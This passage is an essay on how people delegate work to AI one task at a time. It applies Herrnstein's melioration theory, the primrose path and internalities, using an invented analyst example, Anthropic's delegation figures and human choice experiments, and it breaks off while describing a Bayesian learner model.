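# Melioration, the primrose path and the tyranny of small decisions in stepwise delegation to AI

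## Stepwise delegation and what it means for a total to be unchosen

Stepwise delegation is the transfer of work and decisions from a person to an AI system one task at a time. For example, someone lets a chatbot draft an email, some weeks later lets it answer routine emails, and later still lets it choose which emails to answer. Each time, the person only compares doing that task themselves with letting the system do it. Together, these small decisions determine how much of the person's work AI does, even though the person never has to decide on that total.

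The worry about stepwise delegation is that every step can be sensible while the total is something the person never wanted. Psychologists, economists and philosophers described series of choices like this well before anyone could delegate to an AI, and they disagree about what goes wrong in them, or whether anything does. Comparing their theories requires a few defined terms and one worked example.

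### The analyst and her hundred tasks

A *handover* is a person's single decision to let an AI system do a task or make a choice that the person used to handle. The *delegation level*, written d, is the share of a person's recurring tasks that AI does over a recent period. It ranges from 0 (the person does them all) to 1 (AI does them all).

Imagine an analyst with 100 recurring tasks in a normal week. Fifty are drafting: summaries, tables with a paragraph of comment, replies to standard questions. Thirty are checks on figures. The other twenty are decisions about what to report, meaning which numbers go to the board, which end up in an appendix and which she leaves out. In January she does all of it herself, so d = 0. She hands over the drafting in February, the checking in April and the decisions about what to report in June, and d climbs to 0.5, then 0.8, then 1. (It lags a little. If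 she counts over the last four weeks, then one week after the first handover AI has done 50 of 400 tasks, and d is only 0.125.)

She has a good reason each time. The drafts save her hours, and she reads every one. By April the system catches more mistakes than she does on a Friday afternoon. By June it has been drafting and checking every number for weeks, she knows the figures less well than she used to, and its suggested selection looks better than anything she could put together in the time she has. The two earlier handovers are therefore part of the reason for the one in June.

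A count of the hundred tasks hides the differences between them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features on which delegated tasks differ, and three of them distinguish the analyst's tasks fairly well. Drafting is reversible, since she can discard a bad draft before anyone sees it. Checking figures is verifiable, because a sum is right or wrong and a second check takes little effort. Deciding what to report is subjective, because success depends on what somebody wants the report to do, so a person normally has to supply the preference. The same paper defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. The analyst's handovers fall short of this definition, because she passes on the work but still signs the report.

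In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that a person can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. An analyst who no longer drafts or checks still sets the goal of the report, and the system helps her reach it. Once the system also picks what to report, it is setting part of the goal. So delegating the last twenty tasks, which moves d from 0.8 to 1, probably reduces her control more than either of the other two steps, even though it is the smallest increase in d.

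### Why an obedient AI does not settle the matter

Much of AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. Suppose the analyst's system is perfectly aligned. It writes honest drafts when she asks for them and picks the one she would have liked best when she asks it to choose. She can still delegate more than is good for her, and the same may be true of a society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human influence could shrink, perhaps permanently, through many ordinary steps of this sort, with no AI seizing power and no sudden jump in capability.

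Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, although states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes give a hint, since they are freer to ignore their citizens. If AI takes over the work, the dependence weakens. Firms and governments then have less reason to produce what people want, and trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn economic power into political influence. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way. This can happen even if each AI system meets the goals its users gave it, so Kulveit and colleagues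 conclude that aligning individual systems is not sufficient.

Kulveit and colleagues support this thesis with argument and historical analogies. Nobody has yet measured the decline it predicts, and they list that measurement as future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming, openly or tacitly, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. The thesis also differs from the analyst's case because it relies heavily on competition, in which those who resist handing things over lose out to those who do not. An analyst who delegates because she would otherwise lose her job sees where the steps lead but is forced to take them. That is a serious problem, but a different one from a series of free choices that ends badly.

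One of their mechanisms, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, does apply to a single person. Once a task looks like a candidate for automation, people have less reason to get good at it, and their lack of skill then makes automating it more attractive.

### Three senses of "nobody chose it"

When people say that nobody chose an outcome, they can mean at least three things. It is easy to shift from one meaning to another when arguing about delegation, so it helps to name them.

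- The total is *unoffered* if nobody ever put it to the person as an option.
- It is *unwelcome* if the person would have rejected it at the outset.
- It is *regretted* if the person, on reflection, rejects it now.

The analyst's total could be merely unoffered. In that case, nobody showed her in January what her work would look like by June, but she would have liked it, and she likes it now because she spends her weeks talking to the people whose work the numbers describe. Much of life is unoffered in this way. Hardly anyone approved their commute, friends and diet as a package, and it would be odd to call every such life a trap.

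Now suppose her manager proposes in January that AI take over all hundred tasks, and she refuses outright. In February, April and June she then agrees to the three parts, one after another, for the reasons given above. She ends up with a total that she was offered as a whole and did not want. We cannot infer from her refusal in January whether she regrets that total.

Or she accepts the manager's proposal with enthusiasm. In July a director asks why the report leaves out a loss at one site, and she doesn't know. She now regrets accepting the total, although the manager had offered her the whole plan and she had welcomed it.

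A total that she would have rejected in January but is content with in June is hard to interpret, because it can arise in two ways. She may have learned something, for instance that the system's checks are better than hers. Or her standard may have fallen along with her skill, so that she no longer notices what a careful check would have found. In both cases she would say in June that the total is fine, so her contentment does not yet amount to *endorsement*, which means informed approval of the total, as distinct from approval of each handover. To endorse her delegation level, she would have to know what the reports now leave out and how well she would do without the system.

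Her January self doesn't automatically deserve deference either. Someone who has never used the system may refuse it out of ignorance, so "would have rejected" has to mean "would have rejected with a fair picture of what the total is like". If she would have rejected the total in that sense, and also regrets it in June when fully informed, it is about as clear a case of going wrong as there can be.

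The three senses also call for different evidence. Whether anyone offered the total can be checked in the records. The best way to learn whether it was unwelcome is to ask her before the first handover, because if she is asked in June what she would have said in January, her answer will mostly reflect what she thinks in June. She can be asked at any time whether she regrets it, provided she has the facts.

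### A delegation level that moved quickly

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work it delegates to them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026.

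Anthropic also rates how much AI contributes to its research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 3, it does large chunks of work under close human direction. More than 90% of the work stood at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

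Neither number measures the delegation level, d, and for the code figure the difference is large. d counts only tasks that the person used to do, whereas AI's share of merged code also rises when AI adds work that no one did before. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The fifth that Claude did not write would be roughly 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so it could still have exceeded everything an engineer merged then. Some of that fifth is auto-generated, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months, so engineers certainly handed over some of their work. But part of Claude's 80% is work that no one did before. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a human four years.

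The figures come from the company itself, and there are few outside checks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that researchers there use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, with signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. This is consistent with the index, which puts most of the work below the "leads" level. But Anthropic could censor non-public information, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful.

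These numbers don't show whether the people concerned endorse the total. Anthropic as a company seems to want it to grow, since the filing speaks of getting substantially more out of Claude than today, but the company's approval can't stand in for its employees'. Their views seem more mixed. One describes the move to working through Claude as a "crazy adventure". Another writes that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third misses the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other. These remarks come from internal discussions that the company chose to print, so they show that mixed feelings exist but little about how common they are.

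Some burdens of delegation also seem to arise only when many steps add up. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from an internal Anthropic study that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds the company's estimate that in some teams reading everything Claude produced could fill more than half the working week, although reading the output of one more session takes very little time. The account also notes that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. This is consistent with anticipatory disinvestment, but the company was growing and reorganising so fast in those months that the study cannot single out AI as the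 cause.

### The argument to be tested

Put in general terms, with the analyst as the instance, the case for thinking that stepwise delegation can go wrong runs as follows.

1. Each step is locally sensible. At the moment of each handover, letting the AI do the task serves the analyst better than doing it herself, judged by what she cares about and can see at the time. If she delegates on her employer's orders, the argument is not about her.
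2. Steps have effects on later steps. Handing over the drafting changes how well she knows the figures and how much output she has to read, and with that it changes what the next handover is worth to her. For trouble to follow, the effects must on balance do harm. A handover that freed her afternoons to practise checking might do the reverse.
3. People do not count those effects. An effect on one's own later payoffs that one ignores or underweighs is called an internality. If she sees the loss coming and accepts it for the sake of something better, she has made a trade, and high delegation can be a good one.
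4. So the total can be one that they would reject, at the outset or on reflection. "Can" is as far as the premises go: the uncounted effects might be small, or welcome, and only measurement of their size and direction could turn "can" into "does".

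## Melioration and the primrose path

Melioration is a theory of repeated choice that makes this argument precise. In this theory, a person or a pigeon compares the current reward from each option and moves towards the better one, without considering how the move changes later rewards. Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed it in 1980 to explain the matching law, a regularity in animal experiments.

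### The matching law and the process behind it

Suppose a pigeon can peck at two keys, each of which sometimes delivers food. According to the matching law, the pigeon divides its pecks between the keys in the same proportion as the food it gets from them. If three quarters of the food comes from the left key, about three quarters of the pecks go there too. If B is the number of pecks and R the number of rewards, then B₁/B₂ = R₁/R₂. The same holds for the time spent at each key, T, so T₁/T₂ = R₁/R₂. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) rearranges this into R₁/T₁ = R₂/T₂, which means the pigeon gets as much food per minute at one key as at the other. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein counts several hundred experiments, mostly on animals, in which choices roughly followed the law.

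The matching law describes where behaviour settles, and melioration is an account of how it gets there. The pigeon shifts towards the key that currently yields more food per peck. If the extra pecks lower that key's yield, the gap between the keys narrows, and the pigeon stops shifting when the yields are equal. If the gap never closes, the pigeon ends up pecking only one key. The law then holds trivially, since all the food comes from that key too.

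An animal can equalize its payoffs from two options and still earn less than it could. In one type of experiment, each peck at the first key has a fixed chance of producing food, while at the second key food becomes available as time passes and stays available until the pigeon collects it. The best plan is to peck mainly at the first key and visit the second now and then. Pigeons and rats visit the second key far too often. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, put the typical loss at between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

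### Caviar, hamburger and the workaholic

For a human case, Herrnstein and colleagues imagine someone who eats only hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often he has it, but he tires of caviar quickly. A maximizer picks the mix with the highest total payoff over time, so he rations the caviar to keep every portion better than a hamburger when he eats it. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it would taste even slightly better than hamburger, so he keeps eating it until it tastes no better. His average meal is then worth exactly one hamburger, and he gains nothing from having caviar available.

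Eating caviar today affects how much he enjoys it tomorrow. Herrnstein and colleagues called this kind of effect an "internality", a word they modelled on "externality", the economist's term for a harm or benefit that one person's choice has for others.

Their second example is the workaholic, whose habit lowers the payoff of both work and home. Each additional evening at the office makes work a little less rewarding and does some damage to his life at home. As home gets worse, work becomes more attractive by comparison. The more harm the habit has done, the more time he is likely to spend at work, until he reaches the point where melioration settles.

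Herrnstein and colleagues put melioration and maximization at the two ends of a scale, μ (mu), which is the weight a person gives to a choice's effect on his later pleasure. When a maximizer (μ = 1) decides whether to have one more portion of caviar, he counts both the pleasure it gives now and the full change it makes to his pleasure later. A pure meliorator (μ = 0) counts only the pleasure now, and someone in between also counts part of the later change.

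Herrnstein and colleagues do not think that μ is zero for everyone. They call melioration "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice, because people fast before a big dinner, do boring exercise and avoid drugs for fear of addiction. For them, the useful question is when μ is high and when it is low. In their laboratory experiments, μ fell when the internality was harder to detect.

Melioration is most likely to go wrong in what Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, call distributed choice, where many decisions together produce a rate or a share and no single one settles it. Examples are how often to exercise, how much to save and how hard to work as a freelancer. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that such choices can be predictably bad by the person's own preferences. LibreTexts' *Behavioral Economics* quotes their description of how someone becomes a miser or a glutton,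 "through a myriad of innocent, or almost innocent choices". The delegation level, d, is also this kind of share.

### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the analyst's tasks all count equally. When AI does a share d of them, each task she delegates is worth A(d) = 14 − 8d to her, and each task she does herself is worth H(d) = 8 − 3d. These invented values cover everything she cares about in a task, including the time it takes and the quality of the result.

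H falls as d rises because the analyst gets out of practice. A also falls, even though the AI works as well as ever, because the value of a delegated task depends partly on how well she specifies what she wants and checks what she gets. Once she no longer knows the figures well, her instructions become vaguer and she misses more errors.

Her average payoff per task is V(d) = dA(d) + (1 − d)H(d), which works out at 8 + 3d − 5d².

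| Delegation level d | Delegated task, A | Own task, H | Lead of delegating, A − H | Average, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8.25 |
| 0.6 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Delegating yields more at every level of d, although its advantage shrinks from 6 to 1. A meliorator looks only at that advantage, so she keeps handing tasks over until d = 1. Her average rises from 8 to a peak of 8.45 at d = 0.3, then falls to 8 at d = 0.6 and 6 at d = 1.

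This is a *primrose path*. Each choice is better than its alternative at the time, but together the choices lower the payoff of both options and leave the person worse off than when she began. Herrnstein and Prelec used the term, an old phrase for a pleasant road to ruin, in their 1992 theory of addiction.

The analyst handed over the drafting in February, which took her to d = 0.5. That level is worth 8.25 once payoffs have adjusted. She has gone past the best level but is still better off than in January, so in March she would be right to conclude that delegating has been good for her. A comparison with the start shows no loss until d passes 0.6. After the April handover her payoff is 7.2, and after the June handover it is heading for 6.

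At that point she would gain if her employer banned the system, because d = 0 gives her 8. The ban would be a crude remedy, since it would also keep her from getting 8.45. People who meliorate can easily benefit from losing an option. Herrnstein points out that this is hard to explain with rational choice theory, which assumes that people pick whatever gives them the most.

### What the meliorator leaves out

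To find the best delegation level, differentiate V. The product rule gives

V′(d) = (A − H) + dA′ + (1 − d)H′

where A′ and H′ are the rates at which the two payoffs change as d rises. The first term, A − H, is what she gains on the next task by delegating it. The term dA′ is the resulting change in the value of all the tasks she already delegates, and (1 − d)H′ is the change in the value of the tasks she still does herself. These last two terms are the internality.

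In the example, A − H = 6 − 5d, A′ = −8 and H′ = −3. The internality is therefore −8d − 3(1 − d), or −(3 + 5d), and V′(d) = 3 − 10d. V′(d) is zero at d = 0.3, where delegating one more task gains 4.5 on that task and loses 4.5 on the others. A meliorator ignores the internality, so she would stop only where A − H = 0, at d = 1.2. Since d cannot exceed 1, she delegates every task.

This can happen even if she takes part of the internality into account. If she counts a share μ of it, she stops where 6 − 5d = μ(3 + 5d). If she counts half, she stops at d = 0.6, where her average is 8 and she gains nothing from delegating. If she counts an eighth or less, she delegates everything.

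### The averaging window, and why one step back does not seem to help

The payoffs depend on d, which depends on the analyst's recent choices. The *averaging window*, N, is the number of past choices that determine each option's current payoff. Suppose it covers her last four weeks, so that N = 400. Delegating one more task then raises d by only 1/400, but the increase lasts for the next 400 tasks.

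When d is close to 1, she loses 8/400, or 0.02, on each of those tasks because of that increase. No one could notice a loss of 0.02, yet over 400 tasks it adds up to 8. With a window of 40 tasks, she would lose 0.2 on each, which also adds up to 8. Herrnstein and colleagues likewise say of their experiments that a longer window makes the internality harder to detect but no less severe.

Now suppose that at d = 1 she wonders whether she has gone too far, and does one task herself. She gets 5 instead of 6, but each of the next 400 tasks yields 0.02 more, so she gives up 1 and gains 8. The exchange is well worth making, but a meliorator would count only the loss of 1, because it comes at once on a task she can see, while the gain is spread thinly over a month.

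Stopping all delegation also looks bad at first. If she does everything herself from that day on, her payoff starts at about 5 and takes 133 tasks, more than a week of work, to climb back to 6. She makes up the total shortfall only after about 267 tasks. The temptation to delegate again grows as she recovers. After two weeks d is down to 0.5, so a task she does herself yields 6.5, while handing it to the AI would yield 10.

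Starting to delegate is much more pleasant than going back. If she had delegated every task from the first day, the first task would have yielded almost 14, and for three weeks each task would have yielded more than the 8 she was used to. So after a three-week trial of delegating she would continue, and after a one-week trial of going back she would resume delegating. Her observations in both trials are accurate, but the trials are too short for a four-week window.

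LibreTexts reconstructs a game from Herrnstein and Prelec's paper that has the same structure. One button always makes the player wait two seconds less than the other, but pressing it lengthens later waits on both buttons. A player who has settled on the quick button waits six seconds each time, and the first press of the slow button takes nearly eight.

### When delegation becomes complete and when it stops short

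A meliorator delegates everything if A is greater than H at every level between her starting point and d = 1. When both payoffs are straight lines, it is enough to check the two ends. *A Characterization of Melioration in Game Theoretic Frameworks* (Apesteguia, 2001) defines the possible stopping points more generally. A mix of choices is stable if, when a person tries a slightly different mix, the payoffs lead her back to the original one. A stable mix can consist entirely of one option or combine options with equal payoffs. In the example, d = 1 is stable because A(1) is 6 and H(1) is 5.

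If the curves cross, melioration can stop short of full delegation. Suppose the analyst never gets out of practice, so that H stays at 8 while A falls as before. The two are equal at d = 0.75, and she stops there because beyond that point she does better by doing a task herself. Like the caviar-eater, she has gone too far. Her average is 8, the same as before she used AI, while d = 0.375 would have given her about 9.1.

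Comparing this case with the main example shows the effect of losing skill. If her own work stays good, she stops at 0.75, because delegating more would no longer be better. If her own work gets worse too, she also hands over the last quarter of her tasks. Delegating has become less and less rewarding, but doing the tasks herself has become even less so. Workaholics stay late at the office for much the same reason, since time away from work has become even less rewarding than work.

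Herrnstein gives a tennis version of the crossing case. A player whose opponent has come to the net can lob the ball over her or hit it past her. A lob has a 0.9 chance of winning the point if it surprises her and a 0.1 chance if she fully expects it. For a passing shot, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3. Most people say they would use whichever shot is working better at the time. On Herrnstein's numbers, this leads the player to lob about two thirds of the time and win about 37 points out of every 100. Lobbing about 40% of the time would win nearly 44. The better mix feels wrong because a lob is then still much more likely to win than a passing shot, and the player has to resist lobbing more often.

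The curves can also cross the other way round. Suppose a delegated task always yields 7, while H = 8 − 3d as before. An analyst who does everything herself has no reason to start delegating, because her own tasks yield 8. But if her employer makes her use the system for a few weeks and d rises above a third, her own tasks yield less than 7, and melioration then leads her to full delegation and an average of 7. No delegation and full delegation are both stable here, so a temporary push can have a permanent effect. This is not a primrose path, because the first steps were worse than the alternative and her employer had to impose them.

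If neither payoff depends on d, there is no internality to ignore and μ makes no difference. In Herrnstein's example, a meliorator and a maximizer choosing between $5 and $10 both take the $10. If the payoffs fall only slightly, complete delegation can even be best.

AI systems also improve while people are using them. If this adds 3 to the value of every delegated task, A becomes 17 − 8d. The meliorator still goes to d = 1, but she ends at 9, above the 8 she started from, so by the definition above she is no longer on a primrose path. She could have had 9.8 by stopping at d = 0.6, but because she is better off than when she started, she would have even less reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

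The theory leaves open how far back a person looks when she judges what an option yields "now". *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes this gap and tries windows of 15, 30 and 60 time units. Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, objected that melioration was poorly defined and referred only to the recent past. For the analyst, this window affects how she estimates what the tasks yield, while N determines what they actually yield. If she judges delegation by yesterday's results, her estimate is nearly up to date. If she still relies on her impression from the first month, she overestimates what delegation now yields, and in the case where H stays at 8 she would go past 0.75 before she noticed.

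### Melioration without impatience

An analyst who only compares A with H ends at d = 1 even if she cares as much about next year as about this afternoon. V gives every task the same weight, whenever she does it, so the result doesn't require impatience, in which she takes the easy option today and discounts the later consequences.

Impatience alone would have to be extreme to produce the same result. Suppose she knows about the internality and counts all of it, but discounts the future. At d = 1, doing one task herself lowers her payoff by 1 now and raises it by 0.02 on each of the next 400 tasks. This would not be worthwhile only if a delay of 35 tasks, less than two working days at 20 tasks a day, halved a payoff's value to her. If the averaging window were four years instead of four weeks, a delay of about four months would still have to halve it. Few people who plan their careers or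 save for a pension discount the future that steeply.

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as rational choice*, describe melioration as a myopic tendency towards the option with the higher local rate of reward. This differs from impatience because a meliorator leaves certain effects out of the comparison, however soon they arrive. If delegating a check to AI this morning means that an analyst can't answer a question about the figure this afternoon, an impatient analyst would take that into account, since the afternoon is close, but a meliorator might not connect the two. *Addiction and Choice* likewise lists melioration and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that is strongest for short delays, as separate principles that predict self-defeating choices.

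Herrnstein and colleagues list discounting as a possible motivational cause of melioration. A workaholic, for example, may know that he works too much and still find it irresistible. Their other causes are cognitive. A person may be unaware of the internality, or may know about it and fail to work out what to do. The causes call for different remedies. If the analyst is unaware of what her handovers do to later tasks, showing her how V changes with d could be enough to bring her back towards 0.3. If she understands the effect but can't work out the best level, she needs someone to tell her what it is. Neither remedy would help an analyst who knows all this and still prefers the easier week. Whether she has made a mistake then depends on whether she would stand by that preference on reflection.

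## Experiments on whether people notice internalities

Psychologists can test whether people leave internalities out of their choices, because they can set the size of the internality in a laboratory. In the usual test, a player has two keys and is paid for every press. One key is always the better choice at that moment, but pressing it makes both keys worse for a while.

### The two-key task

Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan ran this test in 1986, and Herrnstein and colleagues describe it in their 1993 paper. Players watched a light. While it was on, pressing either of two keys earned two cents and turned the light off for some seconds. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key, the tempting one, than after the other. But both waits got longer as the tempting key's share of the last ten presses rose. Players had 100 practice presses and then ten minutes to earn as much as they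 could. The experimenters advised them to fit in as many presses as possible but did not explain what determined the waits.

The 1993 paper gives exact waits for a later version. If q is the tempting key's share of the last ten presses, the wait is 4q + 2 seconds after the tempting key and 4q + 4 seconds after the other. Choosing the tempting key saves two seconds immediately, but it keeps q a tenth higher for the next ten presses, which adds 0.4 seconds to each of those waits, or four seconds in total. A player who always presses the tempting key waits six seconds each time, compared with four for a player who never does, and so earns 67% as much.

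Pressing the tempting key always saves two seconds now and loses four later. A player should therefore never press it if they count more than half of the internality (μ above 0.5), and should always press it if they count less than half.

In the 1986 experiment, pure melioration also earned 67% of the maximum. None of the 17 players maximized. All but one pressed the tempting key more often than the other, and more than 40% chose it at least nine times in ten. Herrnstein's *Experiments on Stable Suboptimality in Individual Behavior* (1991) reports a similar experiment in which a large majority learned the least efficient strategy. He found no plausible non-monetary benefit that would have made up for the loss.

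In an experiment that Green and colleagues published in 1983, pigeons chose between two keys, and pecks at the first key also counted towards the next reward at the second. According to Herrnstein and colleagues, the pigeons pecked the second key too often to get the most food, but less often than melioration predicts. Researchers still disagreed about the reason ten years later.

### Longer windows, and time instead of money

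The 1986 players may have been unaware of the internality, or aware of it but unable to resist. Herrnstein and colleagues built a "money machine", a computer screen with two hoppers that drop coins, and changed one feature after another to find out what makes the difference.

Each player received a score on a maximization index, which is 1 if the player divides the choices between the hoppers in the best possible way and 0 if the player is as far from that as a pure meliorator. A melioration index measures closeness to the meliorator's division in the same way. Someone who chooses at random typically scores near 0.5 on both, so such a score is poor evidence for either theory.

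In their first experiment, 64 people each made 150 practice choices and then 400 for money. The payoffs imitated the workaholic's. Choosing "work" lowered the value of both hoppers, and the value of "work" fell faster. The coin values depended on the last 6 choices for half the players and on the last 20 for the other half. Both groups did fairly well and improved during the session, but the longer window made people do worse, with a maximization index of 0.67 compared with 0.81 for the shorter one.

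Half the players also saw an arrow whose position showed how they had divided their recent choices, though nobody told them what it meant. The arrow had no significant effect, though it may have helped a little when the window was short.

A second experiment, with 16 people, used payoffs like those of caviar and hamburger. Everyone played twice, once with each window. Those who started with the long window came closest to melioration, with an index of 0.73. Those who played with the long window second scored 0.49 on it, about the same as the score with the short window. Playing with the short window first may have taught them what to look for with the long one, but eight people in each group is weak evidence.

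The largest contrast came from changing whether the tempting choice saved time or earned more money. In the third experiment, it brought the next coin two seconds sooner for 24 players, while for another 20 it brought a coin worth 0.3 cents more. The tempting choice was equally bad overall for both groups. In the money version, each tempting choice gained 0.3 cents and cost 0.6 cents over the next ten coins, and a pure meliorator again ended up with two thirds of the maximum. Yet the melioration index was 0.78 for time and 0.31 for money. As they gained experience during their first session, players in the time version made the tempting choice more often, while those in the money version made it less often.

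This result holds only where the tempting choice's payoff exceeded the other's by a constant amount. When Herrnstein and colleagues used payoff curves that cross, both groups divided their choices about evenly. The researchers think the shrinking gap between the payoffs made it hard to tell which was higher, so players could neither meliorate nor maximize.

Time may be so much harder to handle than money because the screen showed each coin's value as a number, whereas players had to estimate the waits. Impatience may also play a part, since players enjoy a saved second immediately but can't spend the money until the session ends.

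The fourth experiment tested for impatience by turning gains into losses. Sixty-four people played the time version twice, once to earn coins and once to lose as few as possible. When every coin costs a cent, the player wants coins to fall slowly. The player should then press the key with the shorter wait, because pressing it lengthens all the later waits, so an impatient player will do well by accident. If impatience had caused most of the melioration, people should have done far better when they were losing coins. They did slightly better, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

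The averaging window mattered much more. The maximization index averaged between 0.51 and 0.62 across conditions when the window was three choices, and between 0.13 and 0.39 when it was ten. Three choices took about 15 seconds, so even an effect that short kept most people from maximizing.

### Telling people about the internality

If ignorance is the main cause, an explanation should help. In the last experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues gave the time version to three groups of twelve. One group received no hint. A second read that choosing one side repeatedly might speed up or slow down payments from both sides, or affect the two sides differently. The third read which side sped up payments from both sides and which slowed them down.

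| Hint | Tempting choices, first two thirds of the session | Tempting choices, final third | Players who maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 86% | 0 of 12 |
| Medium | 58% | 73% | 1 of 12 |
| Strong | 40% | 40% | 3 of 12 |

The hints helped, but not enough. Two of the twelve people given the strong hint still meliorated, and seven fell between meliorating and maximizing. The medium hint also wore off. It made people suspicious of the tempting side for a while, but with each choice they saw that this side paid sooner, and they drifted back to it.

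Afterwards the experimenters asked the players what rule they had followed. Those closest to melioration often said they had tried to pick the shorter wait each time, and did not realize that this was the worst possible strategy. Nobody who played without a hint described anything like the best rule. Several players with hints described a reasonable rule, but they had broken it on more than a quarter of their late choices. When asked why, they had no clear answer, or said they had not fully believed the instructions or had come to doubt them because of what happened on the screen.

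Their doubts were reasonable. The strong hint gives the direction of the internality but not its size, so a player who knows that the tempting side slows everything down still has to find out whether the slowdown adds more than two seconds. Players could have found out by spending a few minutes on one side only, and then on the other. But the stakes were low, since at a cent per payment and 15 minutes of play, the best strategy earned about 75 cents more than the worst.

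Herrnstein and colleagues agreed that the experiment's results were compatible with a failure to understand and with a failure to resist, but they disagreed about which explanation, if either, the results favoured.

### Chance, feedback and cues

Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, found conditions in which people do maximize. Their participants gave up the immediate advantage for the larger total when the two options differed in the size of the payment, but meliorated when the options differed in the probability of a payment. Practice without rewards overcame the melioration. The result for payment size fits the 1993 money version. Varying the probability is another way to hide an internality, since people can learn little from one win or loss about whether the odds have changed.

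In most later experiments, choices changed the probability of winning. In the standard version, each choice wins either a fixed few cents or nothing. The tempting button adds 1/3 to the probability of winning on the current choice and subtracts 1/15 from it on each of the next ten. The total later loss is 2/3, twice the immediate gain, as in 1993.

Neth, Sims and Gray (2005), in *Melioration Despite More Information*, expected regular feedback to prevent melioration. They had 22 students make 500 choices, and after every 10 or every 100 choices told them what they had earned and what the best strategy would have earned. Nineteen of the students meliorated, and how often they received feedback made no difference to their earnings.

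The feedback could mislead players. A player who switched to the better button still had ten choices of the tempting button in the averaging window, so the next report could show a disappointing sum and make the switch look like a mistake. A lucky player could even win more than the supposed optimum. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) therefore tested forecasts instead. After every 10 choices, two groups read how much they could expect to win if they carried on as before, and how much if they adopted the best strategy. One group's forecast covered the next 20 choices, the shortest horizon over which the better button always came out ahead. The other group's covered the rest of the session, and a third group got no forecast.

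Players made the better choice 38% of the time without a forecast, 46% with the short one and 55% with the long one. With only ten people per group, the differences were not statistically significant. At least half the players in each group meliorated. One player without a forecast, two with the short one and three with the long one favoured the better button. Three people with the long forecast found the best strategy within the first 80 choices. Players who found it rarely abandoned it, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding it.

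Cues about the hidden state of the game work better. Sims and colleagues list several studies in which such cues helped people maximize, including Gureckis and Love's *Short-term gains, long-term pains* (2009). A cue might be a row of lights showing how many recent choices went to the better option. Sims and colleagues also report that in Worthy, Otto and Maddox (2012), a second task that taxed working memory made people favour immediate rewards more. Both findings suggest that much of the difficulty is in keeping track of past choices.

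The abstract of *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* reports that people made poor use of their earlier choices and rewards and mostly followed recent feedback. A different sort of cue, one showing a clear immediate outcome for the better option, could overcome this. Such a cue might work even on a pure meliorator, because following it does not require understanding the internality.

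### Should a sensible player have meliorated?

In all these experiments, the players didn't know the rules of the game, but the experimenters did. Sims and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual verdict. In their own experiment, 12 students each made 800 choices that paid two cents or nothing, knowing only that they could win between about $5 and $11 in total. Seven favoured the tempting button, three the better one, and two neither. They earned $7.72 on average. The best strategy would have earned $10.67 and pure melioration $5.33, a difference of over $5 for 45 minutes' work, so low stakes can't fully explain the results.

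Sims and colleagues then asked what a perfect reasoner could have concluded from the same wins and losses. Their "rational learner" is a Bayesian model that has to infer three things. It starts with a spread of possible beliefs about them and shifts weight towards those that best predict the data.

- It must find the length of the averaging window. It begins by treating every length from 0 to 10 as equally likely.
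- It must discover which histories are equivalent. Ten choices between two buttons can come in 1,024 orders, but only the number of better choices matters, so there are really just 11 different situations.
- For each situation, it must estimate the chance of winning with either button.

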